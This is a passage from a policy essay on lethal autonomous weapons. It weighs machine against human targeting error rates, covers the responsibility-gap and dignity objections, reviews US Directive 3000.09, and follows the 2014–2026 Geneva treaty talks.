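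His example works well for deliberate or careless killing, but an honest mistake after reasonable care is neither. The law requires an attacker to take feasible precautions, not to be perfect. A commander who sends frightened 19-year-olds into a town also knows that some of them will shoot the wrong people. Perhaps they deserve blame in a way that a machine can't, but sending them instead of the machine would still mean one extra death for every ten combatants.

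Some supporters of these weapons add that civilians in a war zone would choose the robots. Sparrow replies that such consent is coerced, because the attacker is making them choose between two ways of being put at risk. Sparrow is right, and the civilians' preference can't justify the war. But once there is a war, their preference still seems a good reason to use the weapon that is less likely to kill them.

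### One mistake in 100 against three

Suppose a machine misidentifies 1 target in 100 and a person misidentifies 3. For the table, suppose also that each attack hits whatever the attacker aimed at.

| | Person, 1,000 attacks | Machine, 1,000 attacks | Machine, 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right target | 970 | 990 | 9,900 |
| Wrong target | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Share that is wrong | 3% | 1% | 1% |

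If the machine and people carry out the same number of attacks, the machine makes 20 fewer mistakes. If the machine carries out ten times as many attacks, it makes 70 more mistakes than people do, even though each attack is less likely to be a mistake. They make the same number of mistakes when the machine attacks three times as often.

The fair comparison depends on why the number of attacks rises. If an army would have made 10,000 attacks anyway, people would have made 300 mistakes and the machine has prevented 200 of them. If the army makes the extra 9,000 attacks only because machines make them cheap and quick, the extra mistakes count against the machine. This is a real concern because commanders using Maven and Lavender seem to have used faster targeting mainly to attack more. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article about systematic killing, warns that autonomous weapons would make killing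 more routine and erode the moral constraints on the people who order it. More attacks might also save lives by ending a war sooner, but that would be an argument for more firepower, whether people or machines identify the targets.

An average error rate also doesn't show how the mistakes are spread. Over 100 campaigns of 1,000 attacks each, thousands of different people with an average error rate of 3% might make 20 mistakes in one campaign and 40 in another. A program could average 1% over the same campaigns by making no mistakes in the first 99 and getting every attack wrong in the last, because a common local vehicle happened to match its target profile. The earlier campaigns would have given commanders no warning. They would presumably stop the program long before the thousandth attack, unless they had launched everything in the first hour. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, an article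 in favour of a ban, lists failures that cascade "at machine speed" among the military objections.

Human errors can also spread through a whole force. By 2003 the Army had trained its Patriot crews to trust the computer, and in 1988 the Navy had told crews in the Gulf to label every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy. Software is easier to correct, because an engineer who finds a fault can fix it in every weapon. Fourteen years after the 2003 shootdowns, the Army was still moving Patriot soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. The risk of a shared fault is therefore a good reason to introduce such a weapon slowly and in small numbers, but it doesn't show that people should keep the decision permanently.

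### Recognising a target and judging an attack

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey (2012) argues that recognising an object is different from judging whether attacking it is lawful. His example is the Harpy, which cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft post from one on the roof of a school.

A camera might fix that problem, but it would do less about two others that Sharkey describes. A programmer needs an exact definition of a civilian, but the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines one only as somebody who is not a combatant. Machines also lack the common sense to work out what is going on. Sparrow gives some examples. An old tank may be in a playground for children to climb on. A warship with a hole below the waterline may need its whole crew to keep it afloat, yet look on radar like one that can fight. An unconscious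 soldier may look like a soldier lying in ambush.

Sharkey makes a similar distinction about proportionality, the duty to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. The easy part is choosing the weapon and aim that will do the least harm, which the American military already has software for. For an attack near a school with 200 children, the software might find a bomb that would kill 50 of them instead of all 200. The hard part is deciding whether to attack at all. A machine could identify every person and building correctly and still get this decision wrong, so fewer misidentifications would not help.

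Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would block any attack that the rules forbid. Sharkey points out that the governor would depend on other systems to identify civilians, and that those systems did not yet exist. Another proposal is for the robot to refer uncertain cases to a person. Sparrow objects that if a machine can't judge hard cases, it can't reliably identify which cases are hard. The Air Force's overconfident missile-finding program had a similar problem.

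The best reply is to use these weapons only where a person can make most of the judgement beforehand. Sparrow accepts this. Few civilians are present in anti-submarine warfare, and tanks and artillery are fairly easy to tell from cars. If a commander knows that civilians have left an area and that destroying any tank there would be worthwhile, the machine only has to recognise tanks, which Sparrow thinks it might do more reliably than a person. Surrendered and badly wounded enemies would remain a serious difficulty, though he mentions a possible "surrender beacon" that forces could switch on to show that they had stopped fighting.

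Sharkey and Sparrow both wrote before modern language models. One such model now reportedly drafts legal justifications for strikes in the Maven system, which makes it harder to claim that software can do nothing with legal concepts. But writing an argument from a file is much easier than noticing, through a drone's camera, that a man has given up. Wood and Rebera argued in 2026 that software may identify a combatant correctly and still miss the reason to hold fire. This is a newer version of Sharkey's objection, and it doesn't depend on the limits of 2012 technology.

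### Who answers for a mistake

In *Killer Robots*, an article from 2007, Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon did. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for wrongful deaths.
2. It is unfair to blame people for actions that they could neither control nor foresee.
3. The more a weapon decides for itself, the less its programmers and commanders can control or foresee what it does.
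4. Punishing the machine makes no sense.
5. So at some level of autonomy nobody is left to blame, and using the weapon is wrong.

Later writers call this a "responsibility gap". Sharkey adds that, in practice, the commander, the person who programmed the mission, the manufacturer and the officials who decided to deploy the weapon could all blame one another, or claim that someone had tampered with it.

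Arkin replies that a robot is no more a moral agent than any other weapon, so a human must always bear responsibility for its use. Sharkey quotes Anderson and Waxman, who call trials after the event "just one of many mechanisms" for enforcing the law and worry that insisting on individual criminal liability could block machines that would reduce harm to civilians. Sharkey answers that many more civilians could die if nobody had to fear the consequences.

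By 2016 Sparrow had become less sure of his argument, which he said had been controversial. He suspected it depended on a more demanding idea of autonomy than the one he was now using. At least some planned weapons seemed likely to have no agency of their own, so arguably they would just carry out the intentions of whoever launched them. Step 3 is also doubtful for simpler weapons. A commander may not know which truck a weapon will hit, but can foresee that a weapon built to hit trucks may hit a civilian one.

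Responsibility is also often hard to establish when people decide, as it was after the strike on the school in Minab and the death of Nathan White.

A state could partly close the accountability gap by committing to pay for every wrongful death its autonomous weapons cause, whoever was at fault. That would compensate families and give armies a reason to be careful. It would not satisfy someone who thinks there must be a person who deserves the blame for a wrongful death.

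### A human decision before each death

The philosopher Peter Asaro thinks the law requires a person to decide. Kahn (2022) quotes him as writing that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life", and calls this view "Prohibitionism".

Asaro compares killing in war with a trial. A defendant has a right to question the rules and how they apply to his case, and to have human beings consider his answer. A program that convicted fewer innocent people than juries do would not give him that hearing. Asaro thinks that killing lawfully in war likewise requires a person to consider the lives at stake, and that correctly sorting people into combatants and civilians is not enough.

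But battle is very unlike a trial. Soldiers may lawfully shell an enemy position without considering each man in it or giving him a hearing. The law does require an attacker to consider civilians, but a commander can do so for an attack as a whole. Arguably, a commander who approves an area, a time and a target profile has made a human decision, although a much vaguer one than approving a strike on a particular truck.

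Asaro's standard would also rule out many approvals given by humans. He wants the person who decides to have enough time, training and information, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name from Lavender has taken too little time, whatever their training and information. Replacing that officer with a machine would remove little deliberation, though Asaro would say the army should give the officer more time.

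He also makes a practical point that seems harder to answer. If a machine identifies targets better than a person does, it can advise that person. In the example above, the machine proposes 1,000 attacks and 10 are wrong. If a reviewer catches half of those, only 5 wrong attacks go ahead, fewer than either would make alone. The drawback is that the reviewer will also reject some good proposals and take time over all of them.

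Fewer mistakes justify using the machine's identifications, but not letting it fire by itself. To justify that, Arkin would have to show that a human reviewer has no time, has no working link to the weapon, or makes the results worse. Missile defence sometimes leaves no time for review, and jamming can cut the link to a drone. Reviewers could make the results worse by approving everything or by rejecting good proposals out of distrust, but armies could test for that before removing them.

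### Respect for the people attacked

A different objection applies even when the machine correctly identifies an enemy soldier. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons reduce people to data points and cannot understand the value of a human life. According to ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, said that using unmanned systems to apply force in law enforcement was an "affront to human dignity".

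Sparrow tries to explain the affront by starting from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's principle that whatever one person intentionally does to another must be "aimed at him as a subject", even in war. A soldier who decides that someone is a combatant, and so may be killed, is still treating him as a person with rights that could have protected him. When a robot picks the target, nobody seems to have considered him at all.

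Sparrow then raises the difficulty that, if the robot is only a tool, the relationship is between the victim and the officer who launched it. That officer doesn't know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away. If firing the missile is compatible with respect, it is unclear why launching the robot is not.

Sparrow bases his argument for banning autonomous weapons on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as contempt depends partly on what people in a society think. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people. He takes this to mean that most people think such killing treats the victims like vermin, and concludes that it is disrespectful and that a treaty should ban it. He admits that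 this is a weaker basis than critics of the weapons might like.

The argument that killing by machine is disrespectful may be weaker than he allows. People may be hostile to robots because they expect them to malfunction or get out of control, in which case good evidence of safety would change their minds. The conventions also seem inconsistent. The cluster munitions treaty exempts shells that search for a vehicle and kill its crew without anyone having chosen that vehicle, yet these shells have caused much less outcry than "killer robots". And a civilian whom a soldier shoots by mistake gets little benefit from the soldier's capacity for respect. Still, Arkin's evidence can't refute the argument, because cutting a machine's error rate from 3% to 1% gives someone who holds this view no reason to abandon it.

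### Restraint without autonomy

One of Arkin's best arguments is that a robot can hold fire because it has no life to protect. But this argument supports taking soldiers out of danger, which remotely operated weapons also do. If an armed vehicle waits for a second sensor reading and the enemy destroys it, its operator is unharmed whether or not the vehicle could have fired by itself.

Being out of danger does not by itself make operators careful. The drone crew who dismissed reports of children in Uruzgan were in Nevada, although they thought they were protecting American troops on the ground. Arkin himself writes about "numbed killing", in which operators far from the battlefield can pretend that no human beings are dying. This criticism of remote control is fair, but the person who launches an autonomous weapon is usually even further from the moment of killing.

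Remote control also needs a communications link. Sparrow notes that satellites can carry only so much drone video, that an enemy would probably attack them early in a major war, and that submarines have to keep radio silence to avoid detection. Jamming in Ukraine has caused similar problems on a smaller scale. In these conditions, an unmanned weapon may be able to attack only if it makes the final decision itself. Programming it to break off whenever it lost contact with its operator would be more restrained, but an enemy with a jammer could then defeat it every time.

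## Rules on delegation: the US directive and the Geneva talks

In 2012 the US Department of Defense adopted Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which binds only the American military. Under the directive, an armed drone meant to attack only targets that a person has chosen must not pick new ones if it loses contact with its operator. It may still finish an attack on a target the operator had already selected, as drones in Ukraine do after locking on. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although governments have been discussing one in Geneva since 2014.

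### Directive 3000.09

The directive's central requirement is that weapons allow commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and it sets out how the Pentagon can approve autonomous weapons. Because the directive sets no minimum level of judgement, a commander who chooses the weapon, the area and the time, knowing what the weapon will attack there, may have exercised enough.

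The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Most autonomous weapons now need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. The reviewers consider whether the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts to it, and whether it will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from its operator. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

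Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they do not select people as targets
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, an exemption added in 2023
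- weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment

The second exemption appears to cover Patriot's automatic mode, even though Patriot units killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The exemption makes sense given the need for speed, but it relies on supervision as a safeguard, and Hawley's work on Patriot crews gives good reason to doubt that supervision is one. Safety therefore depends heavily on whether the testing includes friendly aircraft as well as missiles.

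The directive bans no category of weapon outright. Because it is a policy, the Pentagon can also change it without asking any other government.

### From 2014 to the draft of 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the Geneva talks are held, already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

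The early talks were tentative. In its *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014), the American delegation said it could support more time for discussion in 2015. It called the subject "complex future weapons systems", although Israel had already sold the radar-hunting Harpy to several countries. *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), also a US paper, argued that the newly formed expert group did not need a working definition because the law of war already regulated the use of weapons well.

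The group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019 but was no closer to a treaty. In 2023 it received a more specific task, to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as the Dutch chair quotes it in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. That wording let governments for and against a treaty work on the same text.

By November 2024 the draft included a ban on using these weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) said in a joint paper for a larger group of states that they were ready to start negotiating from the draft. By August 2026 more than 70 states had taken that position, 66 of them parties to the convention, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026).

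In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States described an instrument as the group's "ultimate goal", but it wanted one that would not be legally binding.

### The elements adopted in September 2026

The expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the contents the following week at a preparatory meeting, recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed five main elements:

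1. A description of the weapons, based on what they can do.
2. Confirmation that international humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations.
3. A requirement for control and human judgement, with measures to put it into effect.
4. Steps to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and likely effects in different circumstances.
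5. Measures on responsibility and accountability.

The human control in the third element can be quite distant. Italy's delegate said people could exercise it directly or indirectly. Turkey said, according to the United Nations transcript of the 4 September meeting, that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct control, and that a machine could also act by itself within limits a person had authorised beforehand. A commander who launched a Harpy into a chosen area could arguably meet that standard.

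Several governments were unhappy about what the group had removed. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft from 7 July and a revised one from 3 September, the day before adoption. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had singled out several provisions of the July draft to keep. The table compares these provisions with delegates' descriptions of the final text.

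| | July draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons with unpredictable effects | No use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Brazil said the text no longer recognised this prohibition |
| Technical requirements | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Cuba said all four terms were gone; the requirement that people can understand the weapon's effects remains |
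| Human judgement and control | Required, with specific practical measures | Required, with some measures; Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance |

The loss of "predictability" matters because an army could truthfully call a program more accurate than its soldiers even if all the program's mistakes came in a single disastrous campaign. Requiring predictability would make the army find out where the program was likely to fail before using it somewhere new.

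Deleting the language left governments with less agreed guidance on how existing law applies to a machine, although that law still forbids indiscriminate attacks. The American delegate acknowledged that the group needed more time on this, and on when states should review a weapon again after modifying it. The timing of reviews matters for software. Ukrainian developers retrain theirs whenever the enemy changes its decoys, so a legal review of last year's version may be of little use.

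### The November review conference

Governments arrived at the review conference on 16 November with very different plans for the next stage.

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Formal negotiations on a binding instrument |
| The conference's chair | Two years to negotiate a binding protocol |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiations that left open whether the result would bind |
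| United States | Five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument |
| Russia | Further expert discussion and no new restrictions |

Khaama Press reported the seven-country plan, and most of the others come from *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Israel joined the United States and Russia in opposing a commitment to binding rules. According to LB.ua, Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, even though it has used autonomous functions heavily and could have feared losing them.

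The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. Delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on 21 November. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Both the group and the convention's members still decide by consensus, so objecting states can still block agreement.

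Accounts differ on what the states agreed to. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reported that the states had opened formal negotiations. The ICRC (2026) regretted that they had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. A News quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as saying that the states had a mandate "to elaborate within two years", wording that falls between the other two accounts. She called this a significant achievement, although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026.

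Counts of support for binding rules also vary, partly because they measure different things. Khaama Press reports that about 100 countries at the conference supported such rules. Stop Killer Robots counts more than 95 that called for a treaty there and 130 that support one worldwide, which is more than the convention has members. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument", though some may have had a non-binding one in mind.

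### A treaty outside the convention

If the talks fail in 2028, supporters could take the matter to the General Assembly, which can act without consensus. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty, according to Le Poidevin. Governments have made breakaway treaties before. The most relevant is the cluster munitions treaty, which the United States has not joined.

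Singapore's delegate gave the main argument against this at the September meeting. He called a binding treaty the gold standard, but said it would hardly be effective if the states best able to develop and use these weapons stayed out. Supporters can reply that those states already have a veto inside the convention, and that waiting for them has taken 12 years. A treaty without them would at least bind its members, and might make it awkward for others to buy or use the weapons. It is hard to predict how much that would restrain a country that feared losing a war.

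The United States also argued for non-binding rules in a working paper of 4 November, quoted in Edwards's Newsweek article *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026). It said that governments could adopt and update such rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified it. The first point is true in principle, but the Pentagon took about ten years to revise its own directive thoroughly, and it didn't need anyone else's agreement.

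### The accuracy argument in official papers

The same American paper contains a version of Arkin's argument, claiming that state practice shows appropriate autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities". It concludes that hampering such responsible innovation would defeat the convention's humanitarian purpose. The State Department had taken a similar position in 2023, when it opposed starting treaty negotiations. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the underlying fear was that a treaty would hobble life-saving uses of the technology in the countries that obeyed it.

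The American claim is easier to defend than Arkin's because it compares weapons with other weapons, not with people. Guidance can spare civilians while a person still chooses the target, so evidence that guidance spares civilians does not support letting a machine make that choice.

Russia makes a broader claim with less support. Its delegate told the September meeting that autonomous weapons had big advantages that could significantly reduce harm under humanitarian law, but he gave no error rates or examples. He said he saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how its own people control the weapons. Two months earlier, a Russian drone that had reportedly selected its own target killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

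Human Rights Watch disputes the accuracy claim. It warns that autonomous weapons could misidentify targets and discriminate against vulnerable groups, leaving gaps in accountability when attacks go wrong. Other opponents want limits that would apply even to accurate machines. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on those whose workings and effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

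The ICRC wants similar bans and one further limit. In its paper for the expert group's final session, the ICRC (2026) proposed restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as a tank or an air-defence radar. A bridge or petrol station can also be a lawful target when an army is using it, but somebody has to know that, and the use may have ended by the time the weapon arrives. Under the proposal, machines would attack only the targets that are easiest to recognise, and people would handle the rest.

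American warnings about losing life-saving weapons are a weak objection to the ICRC's plan. The plan would not affect a land-attack Tomahawk sent to a fixed building, because a person has chosen the target. Most missile defences could also remain in use. The warnings would be a stronger objection to the ban on targeting people if software could reliably tell a fighter from a farmer, or from a fighter who had surrendered, but nobody has publicly shown that it can.

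A weakness of the plan is that it sets no maximum rate of false alarms. The elements adopted in September do not set one either. A government could claim its weapon was predictable enough without testing it against people doing the same job.

### Patriot and the Zaporizhzhia drone under the proposed rules

The table shows how the main rules would apply to Patriot in its automatic mode and to the Molniya drone from the Zaporizhzhia attack, assuming that investigators were right about the drone's software and that the American directive covered both weapons.

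| Rule | Patriot in automatic mode | Molniya in Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Probably exempt from senior review | Senior review needed, because nobody could supervise it |
| September 2026 description | Covered | Probably covered |
| ICRC ban on targeting people | Not affected | Not affected if it was seeking propane tanks |
| ICRC limit to objects military by nature | Allowed against missiles | Forbidden to attack a petrol station's tanks |
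| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Depends on tests with realistic traffic and interference | Depends on how often it hits other things on the way |

The September text covers Patriot whichever mode its crew uses, because coverage depends on what the weapon can do. Coverage alone wouldn't make Patriot unlawful, but would subject it to the requirements for control and risk reduction.

It is slightly less certain that the text covers the drone. Russia could argue that its operators had chosen one petrol station, and that the tanks there were a "specific group of targets" chosen by people. The chair's explanation supports the opposite view, since the software had a list of object types and selected one itself. If the operators had marked a particular tank before launch, the text might not have covered the same flight.

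The ban on targeting people would not have protected the people who were killed, because the drone was apparently looking for equipment. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would have forbidden the attack without anyone having to measure the software's accuracy. But under that limit, a similar drone could still have hit the same apartment building on its way to a tank.

None of the Geneva proposals deals directly with Patriot's worst mistakes. International humanitarian law mainly protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, so an army that shoots down its own pilot by mistake has usually not broken it. The American directive addresses such accidents by requiring designers to reduce the risk of hitting anything the operators did not mean to attack.
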